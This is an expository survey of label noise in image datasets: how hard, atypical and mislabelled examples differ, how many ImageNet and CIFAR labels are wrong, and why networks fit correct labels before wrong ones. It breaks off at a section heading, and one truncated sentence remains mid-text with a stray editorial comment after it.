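# Hard and mislabelled training examples and how they affect generalisation in deep networks

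## What makes a training example hard, atypical or mislabelled

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class, such as "cat" or "truck", from a fixed list. The most successful classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn the task from a training set of thousands or millions of pictures, each with a class label. Most of these pictures resemble others in their class, but some show the class in a rare or awkward form, some would suit several labels equally well, and some have a label that is plainly wrong. Label noise is the presence of wrong labels, and the noise rate is the share of labels that are wrong.

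Given enough training, a deep network usually learns to predict the given label for nearly every picture in the training set, including the wrong labels. Learning the label of a rare but correctly labelled picture can improve the network's predictions on new pictures, while learning a wrong label usually makes them worse. Much research therefore tries to find wrong labels and limit the harm they do. Finding them is difficult because rare pictures and mislabelled ones produce very similar measurements during training.

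### How a classifier learns

A network is a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, the weights. Pixels go in at one end, and one raw score per class, the logit, comes out at the other. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_c$ for $c$ classes into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. For example, if the classes are cat, dog and truck and a picture produces the logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 67% for cat, 24% for dog and 9% for truck.

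The usual measure of how far off these probabilities are is cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the given label, whether or not that label is true. If the picture above is labelled "cat", its loss is 0.41. With the label "dog" it would be 1.41, and with "truck" 2.41. The loss is zero when the given label has a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

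*Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (Forouzesh and Thiran, 2023) describes the standard training procedure, which is stochastic gradient descent on the average cross-entropy loss over the training set. For each small batch of pictures, the algorithm computes the loss, works backwards through the network to find which way to change each weight to reduce that loss, and updates the weights. One pass through the training set is an epoch, and a training run has dozens or hundreds of them. *Learning from Training Dynamics* (2022) points out that each epoch also produces a new set of probabilities for every training picture. Many methods for spotting suspicious labels need little more than a record of those probabilities.

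Training accuracy is the share of training pictures for which the prediction matches the given label, so a network with 100% training accuracy on a set with wrong labels has reproduced every wrong label. Test accuracy is the same share for pictures not used in training. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines generalisation as performance on such unseen data, and the generalisation gap is the difference between training error and test error. A network that scores 100% on its training pictures and 94% on test pictures has a gap of six points.

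To fit an example means to predict its given label after training, whether that label is right or wrong.

### The datasets

Most of the experiments use one of six public datasets.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70,000 | 10 | handwritten digits, small and greyscale |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000, of which 50,000 for training | 10 | 32×32-pixel colour pictures of animals and vehicles |
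| CIFAR-100 | 60,000, of which 50,000 for training | 100 | the same format, 600 pictures per class |
| ImageNet (2012 edition) | 1.28 million for training, 50,000 for validation | 1,000 | photographs of objects and animals |
| WebVision | 2,439,574 for training | 1,000 | web pictures for ImageNet's classes |
| Food-101N | 310,009 | 101 | web pictures of dishes |

The CIFAR classes are meant to be mutually exclusive. In *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky notes that "automobile" includes SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. Web datasets start from much looser labels. To build WebVision, Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *WebVision Database*, searched Google and Flickr for the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and labelled each image with the class whose query returned it. Because "crane" means both a bird and a machine, they searched for "crane bird"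 and "crane truck" separately. According to Li and Zhu (2024), in *Noisy Label Processing for Classification*, the Food-101N images came from searches for dish names on Google, Bing, Yelp and TripAdvisor.

### Four kinds of example

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, illustrate typical, atypical and mislabelled examples with pictures from the "lobster" class of CIFAR-100. The typical example is a lobster that looks like the others in the class. The atypical example is a lobster against a cluttered background. Its label is correct, but few other pictures in the class resemble it. The mislabelled example is a crab labelled as a lobster.

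The remaining kind, absent from the lobster class, is the ambiguous example, for which careful people would disagree on the label or accept several. Measuring disagreement requires asking many people about the same picture. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected about 51 judgements on each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Most pictures got a near-unanimous vote, but *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) analysed those votes and found one picture, officially labelled "deer", on which annotators did not agree at all.

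A sharp photograph can also be ambiguous. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's validation images by hand and drew a box around every object that stands out. One image labelled only "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a space bar, a desk, a phone, a hoodie, a T-shirt and a window shade, all of them ImageNet classes, so any of the eight labels would be correct. Volkov and colleagues argue that the choice of one label is often arbitrary, because it usually reflects the search term first used to find the picture. Classes can also overlap in meaning. *Incremental Image Labeling via Iterative Refinement* (2023) gives "seashore" and "lakeside" as an ImageNet pair that confuses annotators.

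Hard, atypical and mislabelled examples are not always easy to tell apart. Some wrong labels are obvious, like "pier" on a photograph of a suspension bridge, or "acoustic guitar" on a guitar-shaped birthday cake. Others need an expert. One ImageNet picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, which non-experts can barely distinguish from the horned viper, and Volkov and colleagues settled the matter only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The cleaning method in *Robust and On-the-fly Dataset Denoising for Image Classification* (2020) flagged many training pictures in CIFAR-100's "leopard" class as noise, and these turned out to show tigers and black panthers. The tigers are errors, since CIFAR-100 has a separate tiger class. But a black panther is a dark-coated leopard or jaguar, so some of those labels may be right and the pictures merely atypical leopards.

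An atypical example is one that few others in its class resemble, whereas a hard example is a correctly labelled one that a network learns late, or predicts poorly when it has not trained on it. Atypicality is a common cause of hardness, but not the only one. Forouzesh and Thiran list three causes: the picture's class may have few examples in the dataset, the picture may differ from the rest of its class, or it may lie close to the boundary between two classes. For photographs from camera traps, which ecologists leave in the wild to record passing animals, *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) lists animals half out of the frame, animals far from the camera and bad light.

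Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, add a further category, the outlier, which could not have come from the same source as the rest of the data. An example is a photograph of a cat in a dataset of digits. An unusual "7" is atypical instead, because it could have come from that source. No digit label is correct for the cat, so under the definitions here it counts as mislabelled.

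### One high loss, several causes

Suppose a half-trained network gives the class "lobster" a probability of 5% for both the cluttered picture of a lobster and the picture of a crab mislabelled "lobster". Both pictures then have a loss of 3.0. The loss on an ambiguous picture may never get close to zero without memorisation. If careful people split evenly between "deer" and "horse", a classifier that matches the split gives each class 50%, and its loss is 0.69 whichever label the dataset records. If the split is uneven and the dataset records the minority label, the loss of a classifier that matches the split is higher.

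D'souza and four... 

<!-- slip: delete the unfinished line above -->

D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, tested how far atypical and mislabelled examples overlap in practice. In one version of their CIFAR training sets, the atypical group was the 20% of pictures that earlier work had rated least consistent with the rest. They shuffled the labels of another 20% and left the remaining 60% unchanged. After 60 epochs without data augmentation (random flips and crops of the pictures), the networks gave both groups the same range of low probabilities, so no ranking by probability could separate them. Forouzesh and Thiran describe the same overlap in confidence and in how late the network learns an example. Entropy, which measures how widely the network spreads its probability over the classes, can also stay high for both hard, correctly labelled pictures and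 mislabelled ones, according to *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026).

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the mixture of hard and mislabelled examples in ImageNet's validation set, treating the relabelling by Volkov and colleagues as the truth. All 66 classifiers misclassified the same 1,892 of the 50,000 images. Among those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind a person collecting hard examples would want. The classifiers had not trained on these images, and the proportions depend on which relabelling is used. Under an earlier one, wrong labels make up 69%, and the two relabellings agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of all images.

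### Three models of label noise

Nobody knows exactly which labels in a real dataset are wrong, so researchers often take a clean dataset and corrupt some of its labels on purpose. They do this using a table of probabilities, where $T_{ij}$ is the chance that a picture whose true class is $i$ gets label $j$.

Symmetric noise moves a label to any other class at random. With noise rate $\varepsilon$ and $c$ classes, *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) defines it as

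$$T_{ii} = 1-\varepsilon, \qquad T_{ij} = \frac{\varepsilon}{c-1} \quad (j \neq i)$$

With ten classes and 40% noise spread evenly, 60% of a class's examples keep their correct label, and about 4.4% (40%/9) get each of the nine wrong labels. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of airplanes. About 3,000 of them would still be labelled "airplane", and about 222 would be given each of the other labels, such as "frog" or "ship".

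Asymmetric noise changes a label to one particular class, usually a similar one. In the pairwise version, all mislabelled examples of a class get the same wrong label. At 40% noise, 3,000 of 5,000 airplanes keep the label "airplane" and the other 2,000 are labelled, for instance, "bird". This is a much harder problem than symmetric noise at the same rate, because the correct label outnumbers the most common wrong label by only 1.5 to 1, compared with 13.5 to 1 under symmetric noise.

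The correct label stays the most common one as long as $1-\varepsilon$ exceeds the share of the most common wrong label. For symmetric noise that means $\varepsilon < 1 - 1/c$, which is 90% for ten classes. For pairwise noise it means $\varepsilon < 1/2$, so a test at 40% pairwise noise is close to the limit. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) proves that below these same limits, for certain loss functions, the best weights on the clean data are also the best on the noisy data.

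The share of wrong labels in a dataset can be lower than the published noise rate, for two reasons. First, some researchers draw the random label from all the classes, including the true one. Under that convention, which *Reliable Label Correction is a Good Booster* (2022) uses, "40% noise" over ten classes leaves 64% of labels correct and sends 4% to each wrong class. Second, asymmetric noise often affects only some classes. Li and Zhu describe a common version for MNIST that changes 2 to 7, 3 to 8, 7 to 1 and 5 to 6. If 40% of the labels in those four classes change, only about 16% of the whole dataset is wrong.

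With instance-dependent noise, the probability of a wrong label depends on the picture, as it does with human mistakes. A blurry truck is more likely to be labelled "automobile" than a sharp one. Li and Zhu describe a way to imitate this by training a network on clean data, averaging its predictions over training, and giving wrong labels to the pictures it is most likely to misclassify. They object that this simulates the mistakes of networks, not people. Other researchers have paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to relabel the CIFAR training images. The resulting datasets, CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, contain real human errors and include the original labels, so researchers can check which new labels are wrong.

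The choice of label-noise model matters a great deal when telling hard examples from mislabelled ones. Symmetric noise changes labels at random, so most of the images it affects are typical, such as a plain, well-lit airplane labelled "frog". Human errors fall more often on images that were already difficult, so mislabelled and hard images are often similar. Seedat and colleagues found that researchers had tested difficulty-scoring methods mainly on symmetric noise, and good results there are weak evidence of how well the methods handle human errors.

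### Which examples should a network fit?

Fitting typical examples is uncontroversial, and the case against fitting mislabelled ones is fairly simple. If a crab is labelled as a lobster, a network could learn from it only that similar animals are lobsters, which would be wrong about the next crab.

Fitting an atypical training example, such as a picture of a lobster in a cluttered scene, can help a network classify rare test pictures, because some may look a little like it. D'souza and colleagues distinguish atypical from mislabelled examples by whether the error is reducible. More data of the same kind would help a network with atypical examples, but no amount would make a corrupted label learnable. Seedat and colleagues advise against automatically discarding atypical examples and suggest that collecting more of them may be worthwhile. The camera-trap research offers some direct support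 for keeping difficult examples. Training on photographs with less certain labels raised overall test accuracy, with the largest gains on images that human volunteers had found difficult. Less certain labels presumably include more wrong ones, so the benefit of the difficult pictures seems to have outweighed the harm from wrong labels.

For ambiguous examples, fitting a single label may be the wrong goal. Peterson and colleagues trained eight network architectures on the proportions of human votes instead of single labels, so a picture could be labelled 70% deer and 30% horse, for example. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of less familiar ImageNet pictures. But they collected about 51 judgements per picture, which would be impractical for a training set of a million.

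In a dataset of that size, the decision is usually automated, and the simplest rule is to drop examples with a high loss. That removes both the crab and the cluttered lobster. Forouzesh and Thiran warn that losing the hard examples can leave gaps in what the classifier learns about the true boundary between classes.

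## How many labels are wrong in standard image datasets

How much harm that rule does depends on how many high-loss images have wrong labels, which in turn depends on how common wrong labels are. By the most careful count so far, about 12% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong. In CIFAR-10 the figure is probably below 1%. Such counts come from people re-examining the images, and they vary a lot with what counts as an error.

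### ImageNet's validation set

Many of ImageNet's errors come from how it was built. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes how its builders gathered pictures for each class from the web, then asked Mechanical Turk workers whether the object was present. The workers saw one proposed label and no alternatives, so they could accept a plausible label when a better one existed. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of a school bus labelled "passenger car" and a feather boa labelled "quill".

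Beyer and colleagues relabelled the validation set and named the result ReaL, for "reassessed labels". To generate candidate labels, they chose six image classifiers whose pooled predictions covered 97% of the labels that five experts had given to a test sample. Where all six classifiers' predictions matched the original label, they kept it without human review. This was the case for about half of the 50,000 images. Five raters reviewed the candidates for each of the other 24,889 images and answered "yes" only if they were 95% sure that the object was in the picture. A statistical model then weighted the answers by each rater's estimated reliability. For animals, it counted the original label as a sixth rater.

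This procedure left 3,163 images with no label. It can miss a wrong label, because nobody checks an image if the classifiers have learned the same mistake as the dataset, and it can remove a correct label if the raters are merely unsure.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller audited ten test sets and showed that wrong test labels can change which model ranks higher. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels, and people checked only the flagged images, which numbered 5,440 for ImageNet. According to Volkov and colleagues' breakdown, the checkers confirmed the original label alone for 2,554 of these, accepted it alongside another for 597, replaced it for 1,398 and left 891 with no label. They therefore rejected 2,289 original labels, or 4.6% of the validation set. This is a lower bound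 because they did not check the other 44,560 images.

ReImageNet, which Volkov and colleagues published in August 2026, relabels every ImageNet validation image from scratch. Seven annotators trained for the task worked through 97 groups of related classes. They drew boxes around only the prominent objects, because when they tried to box everything visible, the labels depended on how hard each annotator searched. The original label counts as wrong if no box is labelled with its class or an equivalent one (such as "laptop" for "notebook").

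By that rule the 50,000 images divide as follows:

| ReImageNet's finding | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The original label is right, and it is the only one | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| The original label is right, but other classes are present too | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Other ImageNet classes are present, but not the original one | 4,150 | 8.3% |
| No ImageNet class is present | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last two rows together make up the 12% of labels that are wrong. Of all images, 33.3% show several classes, and 1,387 of these have a wrong original label.

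Even this count depends on how the classes are defined. ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and some classes drifted from their definitions during collection. The class "ear, spike, capitulum" should contain spikes of grain, but nearly all its pictures show maize. Volkov and colleagues preferred to revise a definition to fit the pictures rather than reject them. Applying the WordNet definitions strictly would give a higher error rate.

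Two other relabellings from 2020 each cover part of the validation set. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* covers 10,000 images, ten from each class, and Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues relabelled 20,000 for *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Volkov and colleagues give counts that allow a comparison.

| Relabelling | Images | Original label not among the new ones | Several labels |
|---|---|---|---|
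| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 4.5% | 18.3% |
| ReImageNet (Volkov and colleagues) | 50,000 | 12.1% | 33.3% |
| ReaL (Beyer and colleagues) | 50,000 | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| *From ImageNet to Image Classification* | 10,000 | 18.0% | 21.6% |

The error rate varies by a factor of four, and most of that spread must come from the annotators and their rules. The choice of images can hardly explain it, because GPT-5.4's answers match the original label on 71.2% to 71.3% of the images in all four sets. ReaL, for instance, has a low share of images with several labels partly because half of the images kept their single label without a check. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Shankar and colleagues examined 1,000 images by hand and estimated that 30.0% had several valid labels, which is close to ReImageNet's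 figure.

Guo compared ReaL and ReImageNet on the 48,912 images for which ReImageNet's annotators were sure. The two agree on 86% of these images, but mostly on labels that neither rejects. Of the 9,858 labels that at least one rejects, both reject only 3,008, or 31%. So about 6% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong according to both relabellings, and about 20% according to at least one. Guo traces most of ReaL's extra rejections to images whose raters accepted none of the candidate labels, which is a reason to trust ReImageNet more. But ReImageNet's annotators make mistakes too. In one case study of difficult images where the model GPT-4o disagreed with them, they ended up adopting its answer about half the time, so the 12% could easily be off by a few points.

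### ImageNet's training set

None of these relabellings covers the 1.28 million training images, and Volkov and colleagues make no claim about them. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* argues that the validation set is enough for studying systematic problems, because the same procedure produced both sets. That is reasonable for the kinds of error but less so for the error rate in any one class. Kisel and colleagues point out that the validation images were collected up to three years later than the training images, and that some classes changed in the meantime. The training images for "canoe" are mainly canoes, with many kayaks and other boats mixed in, while the validation images show only kayaks. For "planetarium", 34 of the 50 validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires.

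WordNet defines "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat, but the training class also contains ocelot-like wild cats and actual tigers. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to text, on the class, and it classified 23.8% of the pictures as tigers. It also classified 99.2% of the separate "tiger" class as tigers, so it seems to recognise them reliably. By this rough estimate, nearly a quarter of the "tiger cat" pictures are probably mislabelled in the same way, rather than at random.

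The closest thing to a measurement for the whole training set is a filter that Beyer and colleagues built. They split the training images into ten parts and predicted the labels of each part with a strong classifier trained on the other nine. They then discarded every image whose label differed from the prediction, which removed about 10%. Those images do include real errors. A standard network trained for 900 epochs on the remaining images reached 77.4% accuracy instead of 75.9%. But 10% is how often one model disagreed with the labels, and that model also gets hard images wrong. On the validation set, Guo found that wrong labels explain 42% of the mistakes made by the most accurate of 66 classifiers. If the same holds for the training images, more than half of the discarded ones had correct labels.

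### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

CIFAR-10's official labels are much cleaner. Peterson and colleagues collected human votes on its test images to form a dataset called CIFAR-10H. Guo counts a test label as wrong when the most common human vote is for another class, and finds this for 0.8% of the images, or about 80 of 10,000.

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) built the CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N datasets by having paid workers relabel the training images. The noise rates in these datasets are much higher, but they measure how often the workers departed from the official labels, which Wei and colleagues treated as the truth. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image, at a base rate of three cents for ten images. One worker labelled each CIFAR-100 image, choosing one of 20 broad groups and then a class within it.

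| Label set | How it combines the answers | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | majority of three, or a random pick if all differ | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, random | one worker's answer | 17.2% to 18.1% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | a wrong answer wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-100N, coarse | one worker's choice of group | 25.6% |
| CIFAR-100N, fine | one worker's choice of class | 40.2% |

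The same annotators' labels for CIFAR-10 give noise rates from 9% to 40%, depending on how the labels are combined. The "worst" set is deliberately pessimistic, since it uses a wrong label whenever any annotator gave one, which no real project would do.

The CIFAR-10N counts can also be used to check the official labels. All three workers gave the same answer for 60.27% of images, but that answer matched the official label for only 59.79%. For the other 0.48%, or about 240 images, the three workers independently chose the same different label. Some of these images may be too blurry at 32×32 pixels, and others are probably errors in CIFAR-10 itself. The figure is of the same order as the 0.8% from CIFAR-10H.

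Some of the noise in CIFAR-100N comes from ambiguous images, in the sense used here, rather than mistakes. One recurring kind of picture shows a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man", which is equally correct. Other classes are hard to recognise at this resolution. For "pine tree", "shrew" and "streetcar", the workers' most common answer was a wrong class. Some loss functions provably tolerate noise when the correct label is the most common one, but that condition fails for these classes.

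Estimated label error rates for web datasets, based on subsets with verified labels, are generally higher than for ImageNet. Wei and colleagues list 20% for Food-101N and 38% for Clothing1M, which has about a million pictures of clothes. They give no estimate for WebVision.

### Images that every classifier gets wrong

Researchers often build difficult test sets by keeping the images that current classifiers fail on. Guo calls such a filter a "failure screen" and the images it keeps "survivors". The screen is meant to collect hard examples, but it also collects mislabelled images, because a correct prediction counts as a failure when the label is wrong.

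The link between the two is a short formula. Let $\pi$ be the share of wrong labels among all images, $c$ the share of the wrongly labelled images that survive, and $f$ the share of all images that survive. The share of wrong labels among the survivors is then

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

Of $N$ images, $Nf$ survive the screen and $N\pi c$ of those have wrong labels, so the error rate among survivors is $\pi c/f$ for any $N$. The screen raises the error rate whenever $c > f$, that is, whenever wrong labels survive more often than the average label.

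Guo's strictest screen keeps the validation images that all 66 supervised classifiers get wrong. Of the 48,912 images with a settled annotation, 5,410 have wrong labels, so $\pi$ is 11.1%. The screen keeps 1,833 of the 48,912, so $f$ is 3.75%. About 1,120 of the kept images (61%) have wrong labels, which is 20.7% of all the wrong labels. The formula gives the same share, 0.111 × 0.207 / 0.0375 ≈ 0.61. The screen also keeps about 715 of the 43,502 correctly labelled images, or 1.6%, so it is nearly 13 times as likely to keep a wrongly labelled image as a correctly labelled one.

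Only 204 survivors, the 11% mentioned earlier, show a single, correctly labelled object and had every classifier predict a class absent from the image. Unlucky crops do not explain the failures, because the classifiers predicted the original label 0.7% of the time when Guo gave them eight new random views of each survivor.

For almost 80% of ImageNet's wrong labels, at least one classifier predicted that same wrong label for an image it had never trained on. This would be very unlikely if the errors were random picks from the 999 other classes, so many of them must follow patterns that a network can learn from the training set.

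Guo then varied the strictness of the screen, by requiring more classifiers to fail or by giving each one more attempts. The error rate among survivors followed roughly one curve:

$$\theta \approx 1.30\,\pi f^{-0.47}$$

Each time the share of images that survive a screen halves, the label error rate among them rises by a factor of about 1.39. For the 23.5% of images that a single ResNet-50, a standard network, misclassifies, the curve gives a label error rate of 28%, which matches the measurement. Across 462 screens, the curve is off by 1.4 percentage points on average.

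The curve overestimates label errors when classifiers can choose among only some of the classes. ImageNet-A is a benchmark of photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong when choosing among only 200 of the 1,000 classes. Guo applied a version of this rule to the validation images of those 200 classes. Only 2.3% passed, and 24.1% of these had wrong labels, far below the 60.4% that the curve predicts. With all 1,000 classes allowed, 6.9% passed and 28% of these had wrong labels, within four points of the prediction. Restricting the choice removes confusions with the other 800 classes about equally for correctly and wrongly labelled images, so fewer images pass but the share with wrong labels does not rise. The released ImageNet-A seems to have an even smaller share of wrong labels, perhaps because its builders had people pick out clear pictures afterwards. One annotator judged 10% of a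 small sample to be mislabelled, about the same as in ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10 the curve is instead too low, by 10.1 points on average. The strictest screens built from the best classifiers leave only 13 to 36 images, and about half of these have wrong labels (7 of the 13, for example), compared with 0.8% before screening. Guo's explanation is that strong classifiers almost never miss a correctly labelled CIFAR-10 image, so few hard examples remain to dilute the mislabelled ones. The curve is also too low on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of 10,000 images collected in the same way as the validation set. It predicts that 46% of the images missed by all 66 classifiers have wrong labels, but the actual figure is 67%.

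Label errors also affect published "hard" benchmarks. Of the images that ImageNet-Hard took from ImageNet, 32% have no correct label among the accepted answers. But some images that most classifiers misclassify are correctly labelled and hard. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers misclassify and kept the 444 that both relabellings confirm as showing only the labelled class. On these, 36 other classifiers scored 44% on average, compared with 79% on the whole validation set.

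### How human errors differ from synthetic noise

Wei and colleagues used CIFAR-10N to test whether people's labelling mistakes depend on the picture. They measured how often workers confused each pair of classes, then generated synthetic labels with the same confusion rates but chose the mislabelled images at random within each class. Any difference between the human and synthetic labels must therefore come from which pictures are mislabelled.

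To look for that difference, they used a trained network to sort each class into five clusters of similar images and computed the confusion rates for each cluster. The rates were similar across clusters in the synthetic version but differed in the human version, and a statistical test put the probability of so large a gap arising by chance at about 10⁻³⁶. The workers also tended somewhat to mislabel the same images. Each worker was wrong on about 17.7% of images, so if mistakes fell at random, at least one of three workers would be wrong on 44% of images, but the actual figure was 40%.

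Ordinary training on the "worst" labels gave 77.7% test accuracy, 9.0 points less than training on synthetic noise with identical confusion rates. The gap was 4.4 points with the majority-vote labels and only 1.2 on CIFAR-100. Some noise-robust methods nearly close the gap. Wei and colleagues also found that networks became confident in human errors more readily than in synthetic ones. They attribute this to people's tendency to err on misleading pictures, which can contain features that support the wrong label.

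Human labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for artificial label noise that depends on the image, as human errors do. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) damage images in known ways, such as adding blur, fog or graininess. Four classifiers then label the damaged images, and each image gets the label from one of them, chosen at random. The CIFAR-10 version has 45 settings, with noise rates from 8% to 75%. An older benchmark, PL-IDN, uses weak classifiers on undamaged images.

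Islam and colleagues compared each set of labels with the human votes in CIFAR-10H using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. At about 10% noise, the distance was 0.133 for light frost and 0.180 for PL-IDN. At nearly 50% noise, the distances were about 0.5 and 0.74. Mild weather effects and mild changes in brightness or contrast came closest to the human votes. The comparison is loose because the wrong labels come from classifiers, while the people who labelled CIFAR-10H saw undamaged pictures.

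Label noise at the same rate can have different effects depending on its structure. Strong damage to the pictures tends to push many classes towards one label. With moderate graininess, the share of images labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images with that label showed frogs. The noise rate was 49%, almost the same as in the noisiest version of PL-IDN (48%). Ordinary training gave similar accuracy on both, at 60.6% and 63.3%. But the accuracy of Co-Teaching, which relies on small-loss selection, fell from 65.8% on PL-IDN to 44.9% on the new labels. The damage to the pictures cannot explain this, since the networks trained on the original images, and training on the grainy ones gave almost the same result (44.7%). When so many wrong labels agree with each other, a network can learn them as easily as correct ones, so their loss no longer distinguishes them from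 correct labels.

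## How networks fit wrong labels and what it costs

Small-loss selection relies on networks learning correct labels before wrong ones. They usually do, but ordinary training continues until the network has fitted the wrong labels too.

### Networks can fit any labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one and trained standard networks on the relabelled data, using the same settings as for the true labels.

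| Network | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

The networks trained on random labels reproduce almost every training label, but their test accuracy is about 10%, the same as guessing. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes. It still fitted about 90% with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (switching off random neurons during training), which are both used to limit overfitting.

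Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 pictures of 3,072 numbers each, that comes to 103,072 weights, and the small Inception network has 16 times as many. Older theories explained low test error by a model's limited ability to fit random labels, so they give no useful prediction for models this flexible.

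Zhang and colleagues found that networks fitted random labels sooner on images of random pixels than on real pictures. Their explanation is that two images of random pixels differ more than two photographs of cats do. To give two similar cat photographs different labels, a network has to find something that tells them apart, which helps explain what makes a wrong label hard to fit.

### Why correct labels usually come first

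An example's learning time is the epoch from which a network consistently predicts its given label. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared training on real data with training on noise, using fully connected networks on MNIST and a small AlexNet-style network on CIFAR-10. They found that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual examples.

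In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-9, a small standard image network, for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 10% symmetric label noise. By epoch 30 it had fitted fewer than 20% of the wrong labels. They cite an AUC of 0.87 for detecting wrong labels by learning time in this setting, so the tendency to learn wrong labels later than correct ones is strong but has many exceptions.

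The arithmetic of gradient descent explains much of this order. For the last layer of a classifier, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on one example is

$$g = (p - e_y) \otimes z$$

as Bathula and Joshi (2026) write it in *Fisher Rank Inflation*. Here $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, $e_y$ has a 1 for the given label and 0 for every other class, and $z$ is the output of the layer before, the network's internal description of the picture. The symbol $\otimes$ means that every entry of the first vector multiplies every entry of the second. A training step moves the weights against the gradient, so it raises the logit of the given label in proportion to $1-p_y$ and lowers every other logit in proportion to its probability. Because the step also scales with $z$, it does the same for any other picture with a similar description.

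Suppose 100 airplane pictures have nearly the same $z$, and an untrained network gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1. With 40% symmetric noise, 60 of the pictures have the label "airplane". Together they push the airplane logit up by 60 × 0.9 = 54 units and each other logit down by 6. The 40 wrong labels are split over nine classes, about 4.4 each, so their pushes largely cancel. They raise the logit of each wrong class by only about 0.4 and lower the airplane logit by 4. The total is +50 for airplane and about −5.6 for every other class, so the network first learns to call all 100 pictures airplanes, including the 40 with wrong labels.

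With 40% pairwise noise, all 40 wrong labels are "bird", so their effects on the logits don't cancel. The airplane logit still gets +50, but the bird logit gets +30 and the other eight get −10 each. The network learns the wrong label as a second shared pattern from the first step.

The type of label noise has a large effect on the loss. Suppose the network learns only the proportions of labels in the class, and nothing about individual pictures. Under symmetric noise it gives "airplane" a probability of 60% and each wrong class 4.4%, so the loss is 0.51 on the correct labels and 3.11 on the wrong ones. Under pairwise noise it gives "bird" 40%, and the loss on the wrong labels is only 0.92. Ordinary variation between pictures could easily hide a gap that small. Islam and colleagues' grainy pictures, many of them labelled "frog", show the same problem.

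Theory for simplified networks predicts the same order. In deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps between them, gradient descent first learns the strongest correlations between inputs and labels. Random labels add only weak correlations, so the network fits them late, according to the review of this work in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (Stephenson, Padhy et al., 2021).

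Networks can also fit wrong labels before correct ones. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks to add two numbers modulo 113 (so that 100 + 20 gives 7), with a share of the answers replaced by random wrong ones. In the first epochs the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the correct ones. This happened with every optimiser they tried, and with a three-layer network on MNIST. They computed each update from the whole training set, whereas image classifiers normally use small batches. They argue that in this setting a wrong label can have a larger effect on the update than a correct one. Modular addition also lacks the advantage that images of airplanes have, because pairs of numbers with the same sum do not look alike to an untrained network. The usual order therefore seems to depend on both the data and the training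 method.

### The phases of a training run

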